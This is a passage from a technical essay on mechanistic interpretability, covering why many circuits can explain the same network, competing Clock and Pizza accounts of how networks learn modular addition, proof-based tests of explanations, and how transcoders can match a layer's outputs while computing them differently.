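Both names are correct for their own threshold. It might be better to say that the activation falls as more inputs are 1, but an explanation made only of logic gates cannot express this. So the disagreement comes partly from limiting the explanation to logic gates.

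Other disagreements concern input combinations that never occur. In some interpretations, a unit in the second hidden layer computes OR, and in others it copies one of the units before it. In the half of the list that begins with NAND and NOR, those gates can output (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 0), but never (0, 1), because NAND outputs 1 whenever NOR does. OR and "copy the NAND unit" differ only for (0, 1). If two interpretations count as the same whenever they assign the same 0s and 1s to every unit on all four inputs, the 24 interpretations reduce to six.

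Some of the differences are still meaningful. A researcher could force the two earlier units to (0, 1) and observe the next unit's output. The test for consistent mappings does not include such interventions, so it accepts both names.

The search by formula gave a much clearer result for this network. Of 56 formulas equivalent to XOR, only four had perfect mappings, with 12 such mappings in total. One was the not-both formula. Another was NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)), which is the same formula rewritten by De Morgan's law, a standard rule for moving NOT inside brackets. Both use the same units, with some of the 0s and 1s swapped. The other two add a repeated check of A OR B that changes nothing. The two-case formula is not among the four, although it needs no more depth than they do and should have been among the 56. For this network, interchange interventions come close to answering the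 original question. They mainly leave open where A OR B is located, since either of two units in the first hidden layer can fill that role.

This suggests that the large counts exaggerate how much is unknown, at least about the algorithm. However, one circuit and one network are a small sample, and the location remains uncertain.

### Redundant units

A spare unit in a network can create uncertainty about location. Suppose we build a network by hand in which h₁ and h₁′ both compute ReLU(A + B), h₂ is as before, and the output is 0.8h₁ + 0.8h₁′ − 4h₂.

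| Input | Full network | Without h₁′ | Without h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | −0.8 | −2.4 | −2.4 |

With the line at 0.5, all three versions compute XOR, so the circuit of h₁ and h₂ and the circuit of h₁′ and h₂ are both perfect. We can't choose between them by size, because they are the same size, or by testing more inputs, because they give identical outputs for every A and B, including fractions and numbers far outside the training data.

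Circuits that aren't exact copies may differ on unusual inputs. But one may stay closer to the full network under added noise and another on very large inputs, and it isn't obvious which test should count for more.

Deleting units from the full network does give new information. If h₁ were the only unit that computes A OR B, we would expect the network to fail at XOR without it. The network still computes XOR because h₁′ remains. A faithful explanation has to include both units, although either one is enough to pass the circuit error test.

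### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues tried to show that the problem persists in larger networks. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 units. They could not list the circuits in the wide layers, but in the last part, from the first layer of three units to the output, they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. The argument is sound, but the part they searched has only 21 connections, about as many as the XOR network. The result therefore shows that a large network can contain a small part with many circuits, but not how explanations multiply in the wide layers.

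In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five much larger models from the Pythia family of language models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the text. For example, after seeing A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and then A B C again, the model should predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition with a natural mixture. They extracted a circuit three times for each condition in each model, which made 75 circuits.

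Their search method, ACDC, starts with the whole network and considers one connection at a time. It replaces the value the connection carries with the value from a corrupted input, in which random tokens replace the repeated A B C. If this barely changes the model's output, the method removes the connection permanently. In the network with the spare unit, such a search would keep whichever copy of ReLU(A + B) it tested last, because removing that copy after the other was gone would break XOR.

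Circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only for one frequency band generally helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In interchange interventions, internal values from one band could also stand in for values from another. Bayat Makou and his co-authors conclude that the search samples from a set of equally good circuits, and that differences between circuits are not enough to show that the mechanisms differ.

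The researchers found no reliable differences, but this doesn't prove that there are none. The smallest accuracy difference their tests could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. To check that the method can detect different mechanisms when they exist, they trained small models to copy a token in response to one cue and recall a memorised answer in response to another. Using the method, they found that the two circuits did different things.

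Several circuits in Pythia pass the same tests, as several do in the XOR networks, but Pythia's circuits probably describe one computation. The evidence doesn't justify calling any one of them "the circuit" for a task, though it may still be reasonable to name the computation.

The way researchers test a circuit also affects how accurate it appears. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Much of the accuracy measured in such a test comes from connections that are not part of the explanation.

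### When any algorithm fits

The search for mappings ties each variable of a formula to particular units. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that researchers usually consider this too strict for deep networks, because information may be spread over many units. Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, allows for information to be spread this way. Researchers test whether corresponding interventions on a detailed system and a simpler one have corresponding effects. To find the correspondence, they can first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new variables. They swap values of the new variables and then convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear, like the rotations that chemists used to descramble DEERNet.

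In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under certain conditions. The main ones are that each layer keeps all inputs distinguishable, that each layer has activations that can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The set of possible inputs must also be countable, as it is for text.

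The hand-built network for the not-both formula shows why. It fails the condition on inputs because (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same hidden activations. Suppose we add a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(A), with an output weight of zero. All four inputs now have different activations, but the output doesn't change. A complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, compute the values of A AND NOT B and NOT A AND B, and make the swap. It can then convert the result into activations that produce whatever output the two-case formula requires. The formula therefore passes every interchange intervention, even though the map is what computes the two cases, and the network's output never depends on h₃, the only unit that distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1).

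Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice, in an experiment with language models. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "Ann and Ben met, and Ben gave the book to". The algorithm they tested uses the order of the names to predict the recipient. With nonlinear maps, it fitted Pythia models of every size, including the two smallest, which had not learned the task. It also fitted models with random weights. With a linear map, the fit roughly followed the model's progress during training and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

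The nonlinear map failed when the names in the test sentences did not occur in the sentences used to fit it. Sutter and his co-authors accept that their theorem describes a kind of extreme overfitting, and they think generalisation should play a larger part in such tests. They can't give a formal reason for preferring linear maps, though they find it tempting to conclude that language models store information linearly.

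That preference has some independent support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that no one had yet found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But it also describes small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) with clearly nonlinear representations. A search limited to linear maps would miss these representations.

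The theorem does not explain the counts for the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues did not use maps of this kind. Limiting the maps rules out many false explanations but doesn't leave just one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network a variable is. It describes a stricter condition that requires each of the algorithm's variables to have its own separate group of variables in the network.

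### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues think that having several incompatible explanations of a network is a problem if people want to understand it, but that several explanations may serve equally well if people want only to predict or control it.

Méloux and his co-authors illustrate the practical view with an earlier dispute. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, which the network does not normally use, and so give a false picture of the network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that people can still use explanations found this way to predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation.

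But an explanation that predicts outputs correctly can still fail as a guide to control. The circuit of h₁ and h₂ predicts every output of the network with the spare unit, but if an engineer relied on it and deleted h₁ to stop the network from computing XOR, the network would still compute XOR. Anyone who needs to control a network in ways that the original tests didn't cover therefore has a practical reason to care which explanation is right.

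Méloux and his co-authors also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Perhaps explanations of networks are like this. The comparison suits the two versions of the not-both formula, where the choice between them seems harmless. It suits h₁ and h₁′ less well, because the circuits containing them lead to different predictions about what deleting a unit will do, and researchers can test those predictions. Many explanations may therefore pass today's tests simply because the tests leave out interventions that would distinguish between them.

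### Stricter tests and their cost

Méloux and his co-authors doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough. It seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more unit, and in their experiments, choosing the simplest still left more than one explanation. They suggest borrowing two further requirements from causal abstraction: an explanation should account for all of the network's states, and it should give a causal reason for leaving out any component. The circuit of h₁ and h₂ fails the second requirement because it leaves out h₁′, which affects the output.

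*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes two more tests. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that similar components appear for different examples of the same task, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. A component that appears in every task's circuit reveals little about how the model does any one task. These tests could show that a circuit is too general to explain a task, but h₁ and h₁′ would do equally well on both.

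Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance from causal role. Deleting a unit and seeing the output change shows that the unit matters, but not what it computes. They also warn that an unchanged output does not prove that the unit had no role, because other components can compensate for the deletion. To test a role, they recommend predicting where and when an effect should appear, which later values should change and how, and which should hardly change. If h₂ is correctly named AND, setting it to 1 should turn the output for (0, 1) from 1 to 0 and leave the output for (0, 0) at 0.

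Stricter tests require more experiments, and checking every candidate is already impossible in models of useful size. ACDC's graph of the Pythia model with 410 million parameters has 80,581 connections, so the number of ways to choose which to keep has more than 24,000 digits. A search with many candidates can still be easy, as when navigation software finds the shortest route without trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied whether similar shortcuts exist for finding circuits. Méloux and colleagues cite that study's results as evidence that many questions about networks are intrinsically hard to compute, and that interpretability may therefore have fundamental limits.

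In practice, researchers use methods such as ACDC, which usually return one circuit without showing how many others would have passed. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running the search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This is practical for some models, although their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours. The result can still hide redundancy, however. If each run on the network with the spare unit keeps h₁ or h₁′ at random, the connections found in most runs may include only one of these interchangeable units.

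Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across circuits and conditions, which may be the algorithm rather than the particular components. For the network with the spare unit, that would mean reporting the not-both formula and saying that two units carry A OR B, without choosing between them.

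## Networks that learn arithmetic, and the competing accounts of how

Méloux and colleagues searched XOR networks for formulas they had written down in advance. Other researchers start instead from the trained weights and try to work out the algorithm. They most often study modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. For example, 5 + 9 modulo 12 is 2, because 14 is two more than a full turn.

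The networks usually work modulo a prime such as 59 or 113. There are 12,769 pairs of inputs modulo 113, so a computer can easily check every answer. The task is about as well understood as any in mathematics, but since 2023 researchers have published several different descriptions of how networks do it.

### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon gave the right answer for those pairs but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking, and the team wanted to know what the network had learned by the end.

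They concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. They called this Fourier multiplication, but it is now better known as the Clock algorithm. On a clock face, the numbers are 30° apart, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, so it cannot simply add them. It needs two identities from trigonometry:

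cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 150° and 270°, the first gives (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5, and the second gives (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. A second circle on which each number takes up 150° helps, because there the neighbours score −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, the correct answer scores 2 and the next best answers, 0 and 4, score 1, so the lead grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and his co-authors studied used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A frequency of 14 means that each number takes up 14/113 of a full turn.

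Most of their evidence comes from replacing parts of the network with what the algorithm predicts. Of the 512 units in the nonlinear layer, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those units with the formula raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

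This is strong evidence that the network relies on the five frequencies to compute its answers. But a replacement that lowers the loss also changes the function, so the explanation describes a slightly cleaner network than the one training produced. The tests also don't show how the nonlinear layer computes the cosine and sine of the sum, only that they are present after it.

### Averaging points instead

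The identities require multiplying one input by another. Attention can do this because it multiplies the encoded inputs by weights that also depend on the inputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, removed this ability by fixing the attention weights at a constant value. Their network still learned to add modulo 59 perfectly, and they proposed that it used a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

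This method also starts with points on a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. The table again uses a clock face and lists pairs whose sum is 2.

| Pair | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 30°, 30° | 30° | 1 | 60° |
| 0, 2 | 0°, 60° | 30° | 0.87 | 60° |
| 5, 9 | 150°, 270° | 210° | 0.5 | 420° = 60° |
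| 4, 10 | 120°, 300° | none | 0 | none |

The midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, either in the slice around 30° or in the opposite slice around 210°. Doubling the angle merges the two slices and gives the answer. This doesn't require multiplying the inputs, because the cosine of twice an angle t is roughly |cos t| − |sin t|, and two ReLUs can produce an absolute value. At 210° the approximation gives 0.37 instead of 0.5. Zhong and colleagues found that real networks use a more complicated combination of this kind.

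The last row shows the method's weakness. The midpoints of 4 and 10 and of 1 and 7 are both at the centre of the circle, although the sums are 2 and 8. When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and their midpoints are too close to the centre to be reliable. Using several circles reduces the problem, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and his co-authors kept only one of the network's circles, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get every pair right.

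The two algorithms therefore predict different scores. If w is the angle that each number takes up, they are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with a quantity called distance irrelevance. It is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends almost entirely on a − b, and near 1 if the score hardly depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

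Their other measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in the two inputs. For example, if x = 2 and y = 5, a small change in x changes the product xy by five times as much, while a small change in y changes it by twice as much. The absolute value |x + y| responds equally to both. The Pizza algorithm starts by adding the two points, so its scores should respond equally to both inputs. Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 for the network with constant attention and 0.33 for the one with ordinary attention, on a scale where 1 means identical responses.

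Zhong and his co-authors then trained many networks with attention between these two extremes. There was a clear change from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to learn Clock. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they use Pizza on some circles and Clock on the rest.

The measurements show that the networks differ, but not that "Clock" or "Pizza" fully describes how any of them calculates. Equal gradients rule out the Clock algorithm but don't establish the Pizza algorithm, because other calculations are symmetrical too. Zhong and colleagues identify Pizza mainly by the pattern of its scores, not by the steps that produce them. They also excluded every network whose numbers did not form near-perfect circles. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), studies of modular addition regularly find a circular arrangement, but only 34.31%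 of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their test for circularity, and at most 11.55% of the deeper ones did. In some of the others, the numbers formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which nobody had yet explained.

### How the nonlinear layer doubles an angle

Zhong and his co-authors ran the nonlinear layer on every input and found that it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that this doesn't explain how the layer does it. In networks with constant attention, they found that each unit shifts the incoming wave by an angle φ, called its input phase. The unit's output weights also follow a wave, whose phase is almost exactly 2φ.

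This pattern matters because of an exact result from calculus. Let s be the direction of the midpoint and C the angle of a possible answer. Then

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) × cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − C)

where the integral runs over a full turn. The left side contains s and the right side contains 2s, so the integral doubles the angle. A network cannot calculate an integral exactly, but it can add up the areas of rectangles under the curve, as students do when they first learn about integration. Yip and colleagues argue that each unit supplies one rectangle.

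Eight units with evenly spaced phases are enough to show this. For 5 + 9 on the clock face, s is 210°, and for the answer 2, C is 60°. ReLU sets four of the units to zero.

| Phase φ | ReLU(cos(210° + φ)) | cos(60° + 2φ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 135° | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 180° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 225° | 0.26 | −0.87 | −0.22 |

The products add up to about 0.80. Each rectangle is an eighth of a full turn wide, or 0.785 in radians, so the total area is 0.62, compared with the exact integral of 0.67. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely has 512 units, shared among four frequencies, and its error was between 3% and 5%.

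"Numerical integration" is a better name for this layer than "doubles the angle", because it explains why the phases are spread around the circle and why the output phases are twice the input phases. This description does not hold for every network. Of 151 networks trained from different seeds, 100 had a matching input and output frequency in every unit. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

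Yip and colleagues also found that, although this had been classified as a Pizza network, the Clock formula fitted its scores better, explaining 98% of the variation compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. They attribute the better fit to weaker waves in the same units, with twice the main frequency. These waves add most to the correct answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza algorithm fails. Zhong and his co-authors had seen the extra circles but thought they played no significant role in the final predictions. The two findings are compatible if the extra waves change the scores without often changing which answer scores highest. However, the findings mean that a network can average points internally and still produce scores that look like the Clock's.

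### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping groups of researchers, argue that Clock and Pizza networks do the same thing. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues base their argument on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if a modulus is the product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders after dividing by those numbers determine the answer. For example, 12 is 3 × 4, so two remainders are enough to find 5 + 9 modulo 12. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. The answer must therefore be 2, the only number on both lists.

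Each list is a coset, a set of numbers equally spaced around the circle. A prime such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and his co-authors define approximate cosets, runs of numbers that are close together once the circle is reordered to suit a unit's frequency. They propose that every network follows one template, in which units at several frequencies respond to different approximate cosets and the network combines them so that only the right answer fits them all.

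They tested this on networks with one to four layers. Replacing units with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged, and the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as they had predicted. When the modulus was 66, which allows exact cosets, the networks more often learned frequencies that used them.

However, the concept of an approximate coset rules out very little. A wave is positive over half of the circle and negative over the other half, so any unit that follows a single wave responds to an approximate coset. The predictions about the number of frequencies and the preference for exact cosets test the template better, because they could have been wrong.

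Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a more specific claim. They look at the weighted sums that enter the nonlinear layer and model each one as a wave in a plus a wave in b. If A and B are the angles of the two numbers and both waves have the same phase φ, then

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ) = (cos A + cos B) cos φ − (sin A + sin B) sin φ

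The brackets contain twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so a group of such units receives only the midpoint. If we plot their values for every pair of inputs, the points should fill a disc. Under the Clock algorithm, the points should instead form a circle at the disc's edge, since every pair with the same sum should give the same point.

Moisescu-Pareja and her co-authors downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each kind. Both gave a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, constant and ordinary attention gave almost the same results. A network that received the two encoded numbers side by side, without a step that added them, had independent phases and gave a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does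 not arise naturally in practice.

Numerical integration explains a step that the Pizza account had left unexplained. The template of McCracken and colleagues restates both the Clock and Pizza accounts at a more abstract level. They compare the template to a search algorithm that can be implemented with different data structures, and say that the Clock and Pizza circuits would both be ways to implement it. The disc result contradicts the Clock account on only one step. If the result is right, the networks average the two points where Nanda and colleagues thought they multiplied sines and cosines. The result does not change the account's circles, few frequencies or cosine scores.

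However, it is too early to call the Clock account fully refuted. Gradient symmetricity is 0.33 in the networks with ordinary attention and 0.99 in those without it, and a shared shape at one point in the network does not by itself explain this difference.

### Multiplying permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement, and multiplying two permutations means performing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result. Suppose three cards lie in a row. Swapping the last two and then the first two moves the first card to position 2, but doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 3. Turning a circle through two angles gives the same result in either order, so a network can't multiply permutations by adding angles.

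Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalisation of the Clock algorithm that uses group representations. A group is a set of operations, such as rotations or permutations, that can be performed one after another and undone. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to performing the operations in turn. For example, a 3×3 matrix can represent a shuffle of three cards. If the shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 2, the matrix has a 1 in row 2, column 1. The other two cards' moves are recorded in the same way, and the remaining entries are zero.

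To score a possible answer c, a network could multiply the matrices of the two permutations, multiply the result by the inverse of c's matrix, and add up the diagonal. With these grids, the total is the number of cards that c sends to the correct position, which is 3 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. If the matrices are rotations of a plane instead, the same calculation gives twice the cosine in the Clock formula.

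Stander, Yu and colleagues disagreed in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets. With three cards, for example, one coset contains every permutation that moves the first card to position 2. If the first permutation leaves the first card in place and the second moves the card in position 1 to position 2, their product is in this coset, wherever the other cards go. This narrows the six possible answers to two, and a similar check on another card leaves one. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the claim that networks use the representation algorithm for every group, and supports their own view that cosets, exact or approximate, are what such networks have in common.

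The two accounts are harder to separate than this suggests, because in the example with three cards they use the same numbers. The entry in row 2, column 1 of the grid is 1 exactly when the permutation belongs to the coset that sends the first card to position 2, so a unit that tracks this entry is evidence for both accounts. They differ only on whether the network then multiplies whole matrices or combines facts about coset membership. Evidence that the units correlate with a representation, or that they respond to cosets, cannot establish which of these the network does.

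In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) judged both accounts incomplete and proposed a circuit that draws on each. They tested the circuit by using it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

### Proofs as tests of explanations

Modulo 59 there are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. But this proof requires no understanding of what the layers compute. Showing that an explanation and a network give the same outputs doesn't require it either, which is why the replica of DEERNet gave so little information about DEERNet's weights.

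Yip and colleagues therefore consider how much computation a proof needs. They build on work by Gross and colleagues, who argued that a short proof of a meaningful guarantee requires knowledge of the mechanism. A proof that avoids running every input has to use some regularity in the weights, and the explanation has to identify that regularity.

In a simplified example, an explanation implies that the correct answer always leads every other answer by at least 1. The real weights differ from the idealised ones, and a calculation shows that this difference can change the lead by at most 0.3. The lead is then at least 0.7 for every input, so the network is always right. If the difference could change the lead by as much as 1.2, the proof would fail. If the predicted lead varied between inputs, the proof could still cover those where it was more than 1.2, and their share would be a lower bound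 on the network's accuracy.

This is a stricter test than matching outputs for two reasons. First, the proof is about the whole trained network, so it must allow for the worst possible effect of anything the explanation leaves out. In the XOR network with a spare unit, a circuit could ignore the spare unit and still give every correct output, but a proof would have to allow for that unit's effect. Second, errors in an explanation can't cancel out unnoticed. If the weights lack the structure that the explanation describes, the proof's allowance for the difference becomes so large that its guarantee is useless.

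Yip and colleagues proved a limit on how far the nonlinear layer can differ from exact integration, not on accuracy. Calculating this limit takes a number of steps proportional to the number of weights and doesn't require running the layer on every pair of inputs.

| Frequency | Measured error | Proven upper limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

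An error limit of 100% would be uninformative, and even a crude argument gives a limit of about 85%. These limits are therefore informative but weak, especially for frequency 12. In the networks from other seeds where the integration account fitted well, the median limit was 40%.

Most of the gap between the two columns comes from the proof, not from the network. The rectangles are too dense in some places and too sparse in others, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and his co-authors say they do not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently, so the proof has to assume the worst case. They treat this as a sign that their understanding of the layer is incomplete, which seems fair. But a weak bound could mean either that the explanation is missing something about the network or that the researchers lack the mathematics to use the explanation well.

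Proving a strong bound shows that the structure an explanation describes is in the weights, but not that the explanation is the only correct one. Two descriptions could each capture enough of the weights to prove the same accuracy, just as the grid entries for the three cards fit both accounts.

### Deciding when two networks share an interpretation

The argument over Clock and Pizza is partly about what counts as the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a criterion: two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate this without having to say what either interpretation is. For two networks, X and Y, the procedure is as follows:

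1. Change parts of X that do not affect its behaviour on the task. This gives a variant that should have the same interpretation as X.
2. Measure how well a linear map converts the activations of X into those of the variant, and back again. Do the same for X and Y.
3. Record whether X is closer to its variant or to Y.
4. Repeat with new variants, and with X and Y exchanged.

The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants, 0.5 if it is closer to them three quarters of the time, and 1 if it is closer to them only half the time, which means the activations don't distinguish the networks.

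Sun and Toneva checked the method on networks they had designed, so they knew which algorithm each one used. The networks decided whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10. Four designs sorted the list and two counted duplicates, and each design had 100 variants. Networks with the same design scored high. The sorting designs averaged 0.43 as a group but only 0.01 when compared with the counting designs, so the score seems to reflect broad similarities as well as exact matches.

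They then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on predicting who receives something in a sentence. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. When a small model and a larger one have a high score, a researcher might be able to study the small model and apply the interpretation to the larger one.

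The method still requires researchers to find a circuit first, because they have to know which parts of a network they can change safely. If many circuits pass the usual tests, as in the XOR networks, which one researchers choose may affect the variants and therefore the score.

Sun and Toneva also argue that equivalence makes sense only at a chosen level of abstraction. Suppose, in modular addition, that one network adds angles using frequencies 14 and 35, and another uses 41 and 52. Nanda and colleagues would say that they use the same algorithm. But no linear map can turn waves of one frequency into waves of another across all the inputs, so each network should be closer to its own variants than to the other's, and the score should be near 0. Researchers would have to decide whether the frequencies are part of the interpretation before using the score to judge whether two such networks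 share one.

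## Simplified copies that match a layer but compute it differently

The networks that learn modular addition are small enough for researchers to study their nonlinear layers one unit at a time. In a large language model, each nonlinear layer has thousands of units, many of them polysemantic. So since 2024, researchers have often trained a simplified copy of the layer, called a transcoder, and interpreted the copy instead. The names they find for the copy's functions also describe the original layer only if both compute their outputs in the same way.

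### Why researchers copy a layer

A sparse autoencoder, like the one Gorton used on InceptionV1, helps name what is present at one point in the network, but doesn't help follow it through the next nonlinear layer. Suppose a unit in that layer computes ReLU(A + C − 1), where A and C are the strengths of two of the autoencoder's directions. Raising A from 0 to 1 raises the unit's activation by 1 if C is 1, and not at all if C is 0. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that an interpretable direction typically involves a great many units, each with its own nonlinearity. Circuits traced through all of them become too large to use, or fail to separate what happens on one input from what happens in general.

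A transcoder avoids this by receiving the layer's input x and learning to predict its output y:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x − bᵢ)

y ≈ Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Unit i measures how strongly x contains the pattern eᵢ and adds a matching amount of dᵢ to the output. The transcoder has more units than the original layer, but a training penalty keeps most of them at zero for any one input. Before a later transcoder unit's ReLU is applied, an earlier unit's direct effect on it is the earlier unit's activation times a fixed weight. With an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, the earlier unit contributes 1.5 whatever else is active. Dunefsky and his co-authors trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that they did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

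However, an autoencoder only has to describe activations, while a transcoder has to reproduce a calculation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, writes that he underrated this difference at first. He argues that if an autoencoder's directions are easy to name and add up to the right activations, they are a valid account of what the activations contain, even if an inconvenient one. This may be slightly generous, since the same activations could stand for one car or two dogs in the earlier example. But even a transcoder whose units are all easy to name and whose predictions are almost perfect can compute those predictions differently from the layer. It may then behave differently from the layer on unfamiliar inputs.

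A transcoder's method can't differ very much from the layer's, because it replaces one layer at a time and has only a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to sorting a list. Many algorithms give the same sorted list, but two algorithms whose memory matches after every step are probably the same. He then built an example in which a transcoder matches a single layer's output but still computes it differently.

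### A unit that recognises one data point

The layer in Olah's experiment computes the absolute value of each number in its input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A faithful transcoder needs two units for each dimension, one for positive values and one for negative. In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly these units.

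Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder grew a new unit that adds the following to the output:

p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

For instance, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the ReLU outputs x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 when this sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. It gives 1 for p and 0 for (1, 1, 0, …), so the unit activates on p and outputs p. The true layer has no special mechanism for p. The transcoder's ordinary units for the first three dimensions also shifted so that they stayed at zero on p.

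The sparsity penalty explains why. It roughly counts active units, and the new unit lowers the count.

| Input | Active units in the faithful solution | Active units with the unit for p |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0, 0, 0, …) | 1 | 1 |
| p | 3 | 1 |

Across 1,000 inputs that include 50 copies of p, the new unit reduces the total number of activations by 100. It also introduces some error on other inputs, because the shifted units no longer respond to exactly one dimension each. Olah found that whether such units appear depends on how often the data point occurs multiplied by the weight of the penalty. If either is zero, memorising has no benefit for the transcoder.

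Real networks probably do memorise some of their training data, and a unit for a memorised passage would describe the layer correctly. But the transcoder looks the same whether or not the layer memorised the passage, so someone who found the unit for p would naturally conclude that the layer had memorised p, even if it had not.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

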